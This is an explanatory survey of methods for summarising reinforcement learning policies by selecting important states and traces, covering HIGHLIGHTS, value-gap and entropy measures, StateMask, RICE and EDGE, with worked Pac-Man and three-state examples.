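# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through important states and the traces that follow them

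## Explaining a whole policy with a short set of examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Such agents play games, steer robots and recommend medical treatments. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A neural network usually computes that rule, and people can learn almost nothing about how the agent will behave by reading the network's numerical weights. They also can't watch the agent in every situation, because even a simple game has too many.

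A policy summary is a small set of recorded examples of an agent's behaviour, chosen to help a viewer predict what the agent will do in other situations. People might use one to choose between two agents, or to learn the conditions in which a self-driving car is likely to need its human driver.

### States, rewards and Q-values

A simplified version of Pac-Man can introduce the vocabulary. A runner moves through a maze and eats pellets worth 10 points each, while a pursuer chases it at the same speed. The game ends when the runner has eaten the last pellet or the pursuer catches it. A state is everything that matters for choosing the next move, which here means the positions of the runner and the pursuer and which pellets remain. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interaction as a loop in which the environment supplies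 a state, the agent selects an action according to its policy, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. An episode is one complete run, here a single game.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and most methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … With γ = 0.9, a pellet with a reward of 10 counts as 10 if eaten on the next move, 9 if eaten one move later, and 8.1 if eaten a move after that.

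The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from s onward. Suppose that two pellets remain, the runner stands at a junction, and the pursuer is in a far corner. If the runner turns left, it eats the pellets on its first and second moves, so the Q-value of turning left is 10 + 9 = 19. If it turns right, it goes round the block and eats them on its second and third moves, so the Q-value is 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. If the pursuer is instead on the square just to the right of the junction, turning left is still worth 19, because the pursuer is no faster than the runner, but turning right is worth 0, because the game ends at once.

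A good policy turns left in both states, and both have the value 19. Someone who saw only the two left turns would notice little difference between them. But a wrong turn loses 1.9 points when the pursuer is far away and all 19 when it is close. Researchers call a state important when the choice of action in it greatly changes the outcome, which is different from the state having a high value. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates low value with a state that leads to a dead end. If the pursuer has already trapped the runner in a dead end, the state is bad but unimportant, because every move is worth 0.

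### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the agent behaves across situations. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne give a medical example in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019). A local explanation of a treatment policy might state why the agent prescribed a particular drug to one patient, whereas a global summary would show patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would give each. In an earlier paper, *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), Amir et al. also stress a difference in timing. Explanations of single decisions usually come after the fact, while a summary describes beforehand what the agent is likely to do, which is what someone needs when deciding whether to deploy it.

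Huber, Weitz and colleagues compare local and global explanations in Pac-Man in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. A local explanation can be a saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of the screen that most influenced a move. It doesn't show what the agent would do in another part of the maze. A global explanation made up of clips from different games does show this, but not what the agent took into account. Huber and colleagues also point out that researchers who test local explanations implicitly make a global choice when they decide which states to explain, and that this choice may affect what participants understand.

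Showing examples is a less common way to give a global explanation than putting the policy itself into readable form. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 88 works that take the second approach, either by training a readable policy from the start or by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the original. Only 13 summarise the policy through sequences of states and actions. A surrogate covers every situation but may differ from the policy it imitates. Recorded examples avoid this problem because they show what the agent actually did, but they leave out other situations, so the explanation depends heavily on how the examples are chosen.

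### The summarisation problem

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, gave the problem a formal statement. They assume that the agent acts in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the loop described above. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. From recordings of the agent at work, the task is to choose a set

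T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

of k traces. Each trace is a run of l consecutive states with the actions the agent took in them:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The budget k represents the time and attention a viewer can spare. Showing runs of states instead of single ones gives the viewer context, since one second of footage of a self-driving car reveals very little. In their Pac-Man experiments, Amir and Amir set k to 5 and l to 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps of play. For a fixed viewing time, longer traces make each situation easier to follow but leave room for fewer situations.

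This statement fixes the form and size of a summary but leaves open which summary is best. Amir and Amir's criteria include how much a different action would have changed the outcome, how varied the chosen states are, and how often the agent meets them. They focus on the first, and their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm looks for states where the Q-values of different actions are far apart. They argue that a video of a car on an empty motorway would teach a viewer almost nothing about how it reacts when another car swerves into its lane. Amir and colleagues suggest that one could instead look for the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of possible states. The choice of examples matters in both versions of the problem. *From Actions to Words* (2025) notes that people can take in only a limited number of demonstrations, and that experiments show their understanding of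 a policy depends heavily on which ones they see.

Amir and Amir argue against simply showing the agent from the start until time runs out, because much of what an agent does is uninteresting (a car may be stuck in traffic for an hour) and viewers of long recordings lose attention or give up before anything important happens. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored on average 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. They then asked 40 people to pick the better of two agents from short clips. The odds of a correct choice were about twelve times as high with the traces that HIGHLIGHTS selected as with clips from the opening of the agent's play.

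The openings misled people most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early on, and several participants did describe its play as risky. The openings also never showed its best skill, which was drawing the ghosts in and then eating a power pellet so that it could eat them. Participants did significantly better with traces drawn at random from the whole recording than with the openings. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from seeing only the beginning, so a fair test of any selection method has to compare it with random traces as well as with openings.

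### The research agenda

Choosing traces is one part of a larger task. Amir and colleagues divide this task into extracting states, representing them, and designing an interface for exploring the result. Their main example is a search-and-rescue robot sent out after an earthquake.

Several ways of extracting the examples have been proposed. A program can score states by importance, by how well they cover the range of situations, or by how likely the robot is to meet them. If an operator has to choose between two robots, the program can look for states in which their policies disagree. It can also select the examples from which a learning algorithm would best reconstruct the policy. A more unusual proposal is to have many programmers each write an agent for the same task. The points at which their code branches indicate which situations humans consider worth distinguishing.

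States are hard to represent because the robot may describe them using raw readings from many sensors, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. Someone, probably an expert in the field, has to work out how to translate one into the other. The right interface also depends on the agent. Video suits a robot or a car, but for an agent that gives investment advice, charts of market trends with the agent's action beside them might work better. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to steer the summary, by asking for only the riskiest states or by describing a scenario and asking what the robot would do in it.

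The Pac-Man screen already shows the state in a form people understand, and a clip is a natural way to present it. Experiments with such games therefore test extraction but largely don't address the problems of representation and interface.

### Three questions about a summary

Calling a summary faithful or useful can mean at least three things: that the selected states matter to the agent's reward, that the summary represents the policy well enough to infer the rest of the behaviour from it, or that a person who watches the summary learns to predict what the agent will do. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

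A computer can test whether the selected states matter to reward, using only the agent and its environment. In a perturbation test, the experimenter makes the agent act differently in the selected states and compares the lost reward with the loss from the same interference elsewhere. A high importance score is not enough evidence by itself, because it often depends on the agent's own Q-values, which Amir and Amir warn may be inaccurate in a poorly trained agent.

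A summary can pass that test and still represent the policy badly. Five clips of the runner escaping at the last moment would all show important states, but they would not show a viewer the order in which it clears the maze. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) criticise importance-based selection in general because it tends to pick out extreme behaviour and does not help people understand how the behaviours fit together.

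To measure representation one needs an assumption about how the viewer generalises from examples, which researchers call a user model. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the aim as

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) subject to |T| = k.

Here T is a set of k state-action pairs, M is the user model, π̂(T, M) is the policy that M reconstructs from T, π* is the agent's actual policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. They compared two user models. In imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers the agent's goal and works out how the agent would pursue it.

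How well a summary conveys a policy depends heavily on the model used to reconstruct the policy from it. In a grid world, an inverse reinforcement learning model predicted the agent's action in all nine test states from a summary built for it, while an imitation learning model predicted one of the nine from the same examples. Lage and colleagues picked summaries and test states that displayed this contrast, so the size of the gap is not typical, but it does show that what a summary conveys about a policy depends on how someone reads it.

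To test whether people learn to anticipate the agent, the same researchers showed their summaries to 147 participants and asked them to predict actions in states they had not seen. In a simulation of HIV treatment, participants were right 33 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the summary. A computer model matched to the summary was right 67 to 78 percent of the time, and random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. In the grid world, participants scored 37 to 38 percent and the matched models scored 78 to 100 percent, compared with 20 percent for chance. The examples contained enough information to reconstruct much of the policy, but participants extracted only part of it.

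User studies differ in how directly they test whether people can predict what an agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tasks with a checkable answer, such as predicting the agent's next action, naming its next sub-goal, or picking its overall goal from a list. They also advise including a group that receives no explanation, because some actions are easy to guess. In the Pac-Man experiment, people chose the better of two agents. That task also has a checkable answer, but it is less demanding, because a viewer may recognise the stronger player without being able to tell which way it will turn at the next junction.

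Ratings of how helpful or clear an explanation seems are even weaker evidence. When participants in Amir and Amir's experiment compared the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one, they chose correctly more often with selected traces than with random ones, but they were no more confident. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of computer tests for explanation methods, says one reason to rely less on human judgement is that it risks rewarding persuasiveness. That is a fair objection to ratings, but a much weaker one to prediction tasks, because people score lower when a persuasive summary misleads them.

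User studies of any kind remain uncommon. Milani and colleagues found them in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238 papers in a survey that runs to 2024. In both surveys, about three quarters of the papers offered no direct evidence that anyone understood an agent better after seeing the explanation.

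## Choosing important states from the agent's own value estimates

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate Q-values, so a trained agent often comes with a number for every action in every state. The cheapest way to find important states is to look at how far apart those numbers are. The most common measure is the value gap,

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value in state s. For the runner at the junction, the gap is the cost of a wrong turn, 1.9 or 19 depending on where the pursuer is.

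### From teaching agents to summarising them

Saulières traces this measure to work that Clouse published in 1996. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used it to decide when a trained teacher should advise a beginner learning the same task. The teacher could recommend an action only n times. The simplest plan was to give all the advice in the first n states. They expected better results from saving it for states where I(s) reached a threshold t, because some moves in a game can win or lose it while others make no difference. When they plotted I(s) over a game of Pac-Man, it rose in periodic peaks. It also rose and fell in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a slope, even though no single move decides the outcome of that task.

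Clouse had used the same subtraction to approximate a learner's confidence in a state. Torrey and Taylor calculated it from the teacher's fully trained Q-values instead of the student's half-trained ones, and argued that this made it a better measure of importance than of confidence. A policy summary has no teacher, so it relies on the Q-values of the agent it explains, and that agent may not be well trained.

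### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir runs the agent in simulation and keeps the traces around the states with the largest value gaps. For Pac-Man, it selected five 40-state traces from 50 simulated games. The algorithm stores the last 40 states and actions in a buffer, and up to five traces in a priority queue, a list from which the lowest-scoring item is always removed first. At each step of a game, it does the following:

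1. The agent acts. The algorithm adds the state and action to the buffer and drops the oldest pair if the buffer is full.
2. It calculates I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the queue has room, the state gets a place. If the queue is full, the state gets a place only if its gap is larger than the smallest gap in the queue, and the trace with that smallest gap drops out.
4. Ten steps after accepting a state, the algorithm copies the buffer into the queue. The finished trace contains 29 states before the important one, the important state itself, and 10 states after it.
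5. The algorithm accepts no other state until 50 steps after the last one it accepted, which keeps the traces from overlapping.

Suppose the five traces in the queue have gaps of 310, 280, 240, 150 and 90. A new state with a gap of 200 replaces the trace with a gap of 90, and the next candidate then needs a gap above 150. Almost three quarters of each finished clip shows how the agent got into the situation, and the rest shows the result of its decision.

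If a state with a gap of 160 enters the summary and a state with a gap of 400 follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the second state because of the waiting period, and the clip of the first ends before reaching it. The summary may therefore lack some of the states with the largest gaps in the 50 games, although similar situations will probably come up again. Amir and Amir selected states during play because this saves time and memory and can run alongside the agent's training. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play first and ranked the states afterwards, so an early, less important state could not block a later one.

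### Keeping the examples varied

The most important states in a game often resemble each other, so a summary may show only narrow escapes. Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state's trace if the new state has the larger gap. This requires a measure of similarity between states, such as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their features.

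Suppose a full summary contains two narrow escapes, with gaps of 300 and 280, and one clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet, with a gap of 90. If another narrow escape occurs with a gap of 250, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the old escape it most resembles and, because the new one has a smaller gap, leaves the summary unchanged.

The rule protects the variety already in the summary better than it adds to it, because every new state has a nearest neighbour there, however little the two have in common. If Pac-Man eats a ghost for the first time, with a gap of 200, and the nearest clip is the escape with 280, the algorithm rejects the new state even though it would show a new skill and has a larger gap than the power pellet clip. Huber and colleagues' version avoids this by going down the ranking and skipping a state only if its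 distance to a state already in the summary, or to the states surrounding that one, is below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they measured the distances between 1,000 randomly chosen states and took the value below which 3 percent of the distances fell, after checking by eye that this left no obvious duplicates. They measured distance on the raw pixels of the screen, which is a rough guide to similarity. Two screens may differ in many pixels because one has fewer pellets left, even though the ghosts pose the same danger in both.

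In Amir and Amir's user study, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people most with the hardest comparison between agents. Researchers still test new methods against this family of algorithms. For example, *From Actions to Words* compares its written summaries with them.

### Replacing the worst action with the second-best

Amir and Amir's Pac-Man had at most four moves in any state. The Atari version that Huber and colleagues used has nine actions, including diagonals and doing nothing, and there the difference between best and worst worked poorly. They suggest that overlapping actions were to blame. In many places "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, so an agent can ignore one of them altogether, and two of their three agents did turn out to be clearly biased against certain actions. The Q-value of an action that an agent has hardly ever tried rests on little experience and may be arbitrarily low.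 Huber and colleagues therefore measured the gap to the next-best action instead:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a).

Researchers disagree about when to use each measure. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the worst Q-value in a motorway driving simulator with five actions and the second-best in Pac-Man. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses the second-best in the same driving simulator and in Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river.

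### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if it matters a great deal which action a robot takes there. They give two definitions. One uses Q-values and compares the best action with the average:

C = { s | maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t }.

Here C is the set of critical states, |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. The difference is what the agent would lose on average by taking one random action and then returning to its policy.

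Their other definition needs only the policy. Many policies assign a probability π(a|s) to each action and then draw one. The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures how evenly they are spread, and a state is critical if

H(π(·|s)) < t.

With four actions, the entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0 if the agent always takes the same one. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17.

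Low entropy can indicate importance only if the policy has some reason to be random elsewhere. Ordinary training may provide none. A runner that expects 19 from turning left and 17.1 from turning right can simply turn left every time, and the entropy is then 0 whether the pursuer is near or far. Huang and colleagues avoid this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to maximise the expected value of

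Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ))].

The constant α sets the weight of randomness relative to reward. A policy trained this way varies its actions where doing so loses little reward and concentrates on a few actions where a wrong one would lose a lot. But Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at full lock, a policy can vary its commands beyond that point without changing what the car does.

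Neither formula specifies the threshold. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 steps, divided the steering range into 200 possible actions, and kept the 10 percent of states with the highest scores. They grouped these states into ten clusters by the similarity of the outputs from the network's last hidden layer, and showed viewers the most critical state from each cluster. Clustering limits repetition, much as the similarity rule does in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. But because the percentage is fixed, every policy yields 1,000 critical states, even if hardly any of its choices matter.

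The link between low entropy and importance does not hold for every agent. *CARL* (2025) studied a language-model agent that searches for information to answer questions. The researchers resampled the agent's action in 294 states from 70 questions and measured how much the final reward varied. More than half of the states had almost no effect on the outcome, while in around 10 percent the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. These highly critical states had higher entropy than the others, whereas Huang and colleagues' definition assumes that critical states have lower entropy.

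The definitions explain part of this contrast. If the new actions are sampled from the agent's own probabilities, the reward will vary little when the agent always makes the same choice, even in a state where any other choice would be disastrous. The measure in *CARL* therefore finds states where the agent is undecided and its decision matters, whereas Huang and colleagues' entropy measure finds states where the agent has settled on an action, which under maximum-entropy training suggests that the alternatives are bad.

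### Three states under four measures

A small example makes the differences between the measures easier to see. Suppose there are four actions in each of three states, with these Q-values:

- State A: 10, 9, 9, 8
- State B: 5, −20, 4, 4
- State C: 6, 0, 0, 0

In state A, every action leads to a good result. In B, one action is disastrous and the other three are about equally good. In C, only one action achieves anything. For the entropy row of the table, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, the form that maximum-entropy training aims for when α = 1.

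| Measure | A | B | C | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 2 | 25 | 6 | B |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 1 | 6 | C |
| Best minus average | 1 | 6.75 | 4.5 | B |
| Entropy (low is critical) | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.05 | C |

State A has the highest value of the three, an expected reward of 10, but no measure ranks it first. Best minus worst puts B far ahead because it reflects how much value the agent would lose by taking the worst action, however unlikely it is to do so. A clip of B would show the agent avoiding a disaster, but the measure does not indicate whether avoiding it took any skill. Best minus second-best reflects how much value the agent would lose by taking its second-best action. It ranks C first and, because it ignores the −20, ties A with B.

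Best minus average lies between these two because the disastrous action's value has only a quarter of the weight in the average. Entropy agrees with best minus second-best about C and places B only slightly ahead of A, because the policy almost never takes the disastrous action and divides its choices among the other three.

Someone should see B if they want to know where a steering fault could cause an accident, and C if they want to know whether the agent can find the one move that works.

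These rankings also depend on which actions the designers included. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the value gap may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. Suppose the agent in the example could also switch itself off, with a Q-value of −20 in every state. The gaps become 30 for A, 25 for B and 26 for C, so A is now the most important state. Because the worst Q-value is the same everywhere, the measure now ranks states by how much reward the agent expects, which is not the intended meaning of importance.

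Best minus second-best is unaffected by that change, but duplicate actions can distort it. If C had two identical copies of its best action, its score would fall from 6 to 0, although the agent would still have to avoid three useless actions. This matters in Atari Pac-Man, where "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. Huber and colleagues gave up best minus worst partly because of overlapping actions, but these can also give important states low scores on the measure that replaced it. Duplicates also affect best minus average. If six actions were added to the original four, and each new one was worth 4 in B and 0 in C, the score would fall to 3.3 for B and rise to 5.4 for C, reversing their order.

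The reward function has just as much influence. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the best-minus-worst measure to a Pac-Man agent whose task was to eat the ordinary food while avoiding the ghost. The important states were those with Pac-Man right next to food, because eating it and moving away from it had very different values. Amir and Amir, who used a different reward, describe important states as those where ghosts are very close or where Pac-Man can eat a ghost or a power pellet. If the reward function puts more weight on food, a person who cares most about how an agent handles danger may find few examples of that in a summary.

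Q-values can also be calculated from state values instead of being stored. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* calculates them as Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Huang and colleagues recommend a similar one-step simulation for agents that learn only state values.

### Scoring a whole trace

HIGHLIGHTS scores a single state and then adds context around it. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole traces instead. They argue that a large value gap is less significant if the agent has several good actions to choose from than if one is clearly superior, which is the difference between states B and C. They therefore multiply the gap, which they write as ΔQ(s), by a second term R(s, a), and average the result over all the steps of a trace τ:

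I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s, a).

Here R is what Clifford F and colleagues call a "radical term", not the reward, and they tried several versions of it. One measures how many standard deviations the chosen action's Q-value lies above the average for that state. Another is the Bellman error, the mismatch between a Q-value and the one implied by the next step's reward and Q-value. A third is 1 − H/ln|A|, which approaches 1 as the policy becomes more decisive. The remaining versions use the state's value to indicate how close the agent is to its goal. They prefer one of these, V-Goal, which is |V(s)/V(s_final)|, where s_final is the goal state. In their experiments, V-Goal was best at picking out efficient, successful traces.

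The second term in V-Goal does not serve its stated purpose. If the final state is worth 10, the term is 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so B still scores much higher, at 12.5 to C's 3.6. The entropy version fits the argument better. With the policy from the table, it gives B a score of 7.4 and C a score of 5.8, which brings them much closer without reversing their order.

V-Goal also works as an indicator of closeness to the goal only if values rise from low positive numbers towards a high one. In Acrobot, one of the two tasks in the experiments, the agent swings a jointed pendulum upwards and loses a point for almost every step. Without discounting, a state 50 steps from the end is worth about −50 and a state one step from the end about −1. If we treat the second state as final, the formula as written gives 50 for the distant state and 1 for the near one.

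Averaging can favor a trace with moderate gaps throughout over one with a single large gap. Suppose two traces each have ten states, and ignore the second term. One has a critical moment with a gap of 50 and nine states with gaps of 1, so its average is 5.9. The other has a gap of 7 in every state, so its average is 7 and it ranks higher. HIGHLIGHTS would pick the trace with the critical moment. Trajectory importance therefore puts an otherwise uneventful drive with one near-collision at a disadvantage, even though the near-collision may be what a passenger most needs to see.

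Amir and Amir want a summary to show what the agent does in important situations, whether it succeeds or fails, while Clifford F and colleagues want to find the agent's best behaviour in a mixture of good and bad runs collected during training. Clifford F and colleagues rank the traces, choose the one with the best outcome from those at the top, and use it to explain why the agent's path was better than the alternatives. They concede that the ranking is less informative for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and suggest looking for a few critical states within a single run instead.

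### When the agent's estimates are wrong

All of these measures rely on estimates or preferences that the agent has learned. Suppose the runner has had too little training and still assigns a Q-value of 17 to turning right when the pursuer is on the next square. The true gap is 19, but the runner's Q-values give a gap of 2, so HIGHLIGHTS is unlikely to show the viewer this state, even though the agent cannot tell a safe move from a fatal one there.

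Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may miss states that people would consider important. In their user study, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other selection methods only for the best-trained agent. They suggest that inaccurate Q-values might explain this result. The weaker agents may also have had fewer skills to show.

Value estimates can also overstate how much a choice matters. Amitai and Amir describe two driving agents that disagree about how to overtake. Each agent's Q-values rate the other's choice as poor, but after one passes on the left and the other on the right, they reach the same position within a few steps. Amitai and Amir therefore let each agent make its own choices for several steps (five in Frogger, ten in the driving simulator) and compare the states they reach, s₁ and s₂. The importance of the disagreement is |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|, where V is the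 sum of both agents' estimates. It is highest when both agents' estimates rate one end state as good and the other as bad.

Adding the estimates of two agents requires a common scale. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten also multiplies its value gaps by ten, which does not affect the ranking of its own states but would let it dominate the sum. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1:

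Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q),

with the minimum and maximum taken over all states and actions. Scale matters for fixed thresholds too. A threshold t that suits one agent may select every state of another, or none.

Huang and colleagues see a use for an agent's mistaken estimates. Viewers who know the task can compare the policy's critical states with those they consider critical themselves. In one example, a self-driving car's critical states include red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and empty crosswalks. Treating an empty crosswalk as critical is an obvious error, and might persuade someone not to use the car. The set does not include pedestrians crossing where there is no crosswalk, so a passenger who noticed this would know to be ready to take over in that situation.

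Viewers will find it much harder to notice that something is missing from a handful of example states than to see that one of them shows a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach places a heavy burden on viewers, who must infer from the examples which other states the policy would treat as critical. In a user study with a simple video game, people reacted most strongly to critical states that showed the agent taking a wrong action.

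Amir and Amir propose making importance depend less on the agent's own judgement, for example by combining the scores of several agents. A well-trained runner's Q-values would reflect the danger that the poorly trained runner's own estimates do not. Torrey and Taylor used a trained teacher's Q-values in this way to score the states that a beginner encountered. This requires a better agent, though, and anyone who had one would usually deploy it instead.

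## Choosing important states by their effect on reward or by the policy's routes

A state's importance can be measured without relying on Q-values, because the agent's actions affect the reward even when those estimates are inaccurate. For example, a runner that turns into its pursuer still loses the game. Researchers can change the agent's actions and record what happens to the reward, or find the moments in recorded games that best predict the final score. Another approach ignores reward and selects states that many of the policy's routes pass through.

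### Finding actions that random moves could replace

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that many of an agent's choices don't affect the result. In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Just after returning the ball, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps without harm, but a random move just before the ball arrives will probably lose it the point.

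To find the harmless steps, they train a second network, called the mask network, which acts alongside the agent:

1. The agent chooses an action as usual.
2. The mask network receives the same state and outputs 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the state.
3. If the output is 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it is 1, a different action, drawn at random, replaces it.
4. The game moves to the next state, and the process repeats.

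The agent's policy stays fixed while the mask network learns. As far as the mask is concerned, the agent is part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train it. Its objective is to

minimise |η(π_masked) − η(π)|,

where η(π) is the total reward the agent can expect on its own and η(π_masked) is the total with the mask's interference. The importance of a state is the probability that the trained mask leaves the agent's action alone there. The method needs a simulator and the agent's actions, but not its Q-values or the inside of its network.

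Early in training, the mask sometimes replaces the runner's turn away from the pursuer, and the runner dies. The total reward falls, so training makes the mask less likely to replace the runner's action in that state, even if the runner's Q-values don't reflect the danger.

A masked agent can also do better than the original, because a random move may improve on a bad one. Training the mask therefore means raising the reward when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high. Switching between the two could make the reward swing back and forth, so Cheng and colleagues limit each update. If the agent scores 10 alone and 6 with the mask, the next masked score must lie between 6 and 14, so the difference cannot grow beyond 4. They prove that the difference never increases under these limits, although the algorithm they run only approximates them. Across ten games, the trained masks changed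 the average reward by a mean of about 5 percent and a maximum of 15 percent, in the card game DouDizhu.

An appendix to *RICE*, a later paper by the same group, describes the mask as approximating the Q-value of the agent's action minus the average Q-value in that state. This is close to Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average measure, except that the mask learns from the rewards that follow. In the earlier three-state example, replacing the best action with a random alternative would lower the expected return by 1.3 in state A, 9 in B and 6 in C.

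The mask can also detect mistakes that matter only in combination, because it may interfere many times in a game, whereas a value gap reflects a single wrong move. For example, the runner might be able to waste one move while the pursuer is five squares away, but not five in a row. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the mask rated the opening steps, in which the agent builds up its economy and army, as important. It rated the last steps as unimportant because the agent had already destroyed the enemy army, and its units would attack the remaining buildings without further orders.

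### Ruling out a mask that does nothing

A mask that always outputs 0 achieves the objective perfectly, because the reward does not change at all. It would also make every state look critical. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the mask to interfere at a minimum rate,

E[m] ≥ c,

where m is the mask's output and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In training, this requirement becomes a bonus of weight w for interfering.

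But they removed the bonus in five of the ten games, including StarCraft II, by setting w to 0. The mask can still interfere at some steps after training, because it already does so before training and the reward discourages interference only where it does damage. Without the bonus, though, nothing encourages the mask to interfere more at harmless steps. A middling importance score may then mean only that training hardly changed the mask's initial output for that state.

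Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the training by assuming that a random action is, on average, no better than following the policy in any state:

E[Q(s, a_random)] ≤ V(s) for every s.

The masked agent can then never do better than the original. The absolute value becomes unnecessary, and keeping the difference small is the same as making the masked reward as large as possible. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, can do this without the special limits on each update. To stop the mask from doing nothing, they add a bonus α to the reward whenever it interferes:

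R′ = R + αm.

With the bonus, the mask gains by interfering roughly wherever the expected loss of reward is less than α. The change cut training time by 16.8 percent on average, with similar fidelity scores.

The assumption is doubtful for an agent with a serious flaw. Suppose the runner always turns right into the pursuer. A random action would be better, so a mask that maximises reward will substitute one there and also collect the bonus. The runner's worst mistake then gets a low importance score. The original objective discourages this because it penalises an increase in reward as much as a decrease.

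Cheng and colleagues had already tested a reward-maximising mask on partly trained or weaker agents. In Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece across the board, that mask changed the agent's reward by 29 percent, compared with 13 percent for StateMask. It was also worse at identifying critical states. This is a concern for RICE, which is meant to improve imperfect agents by restarting some of their training from the critical states the mask finds.

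StateMask has a related weakness, which its developers acknowledge. If randomising one move would lose five points and randomising another would gain five, the mask can randomise both and leave the total unchanged. It may then rate both a good move and a bad one as unimportant, even though each affects the score. Because the objective compares averages over many games, the two moves can occur in different games.

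### Predicting the result from recorded games

Interfering with an agent requires a simulator or a safe place to experiment. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs neither, because it uses only recordings of states, actions and rewards. It trains a model to predict the final reward of a game and reads the importance of each step from that model.

A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first converts each step into a list of numbers and produces another list for the game as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns these into one number per step. It combines similarities between individual steps with similarities between whole games. The last part of the model is a weighted sum:

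y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise.

Here y is the final reward, fₜ is the number for step t, and the weight wₜ indicates how important that step is. Other models apply such weights to the input and pass the result through a second network. Guo and colleagues apply them at the end because that second network may not use the input in the way the weights indicate.

The weights are the same for every game, so step 40 has the same importance in all of them. This can make sense in Pong, where rounds begin similarly, but in a maze the runner may be facing the pursuer at step 40 of one game and crossing an empty corridor in the next. For an individual game, Guo and colleagues suggest adding the steps that correlate most strongly with the generally important ones. They also describe a version in which a small network calculates separate weights for each game.

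A step can predict the result well without causing it. For example, a runner trapped in a dead end will almost certainly lose whichever move it makes. In a lost round of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball, but the mistake that put the paddle out of position may have come earlier.

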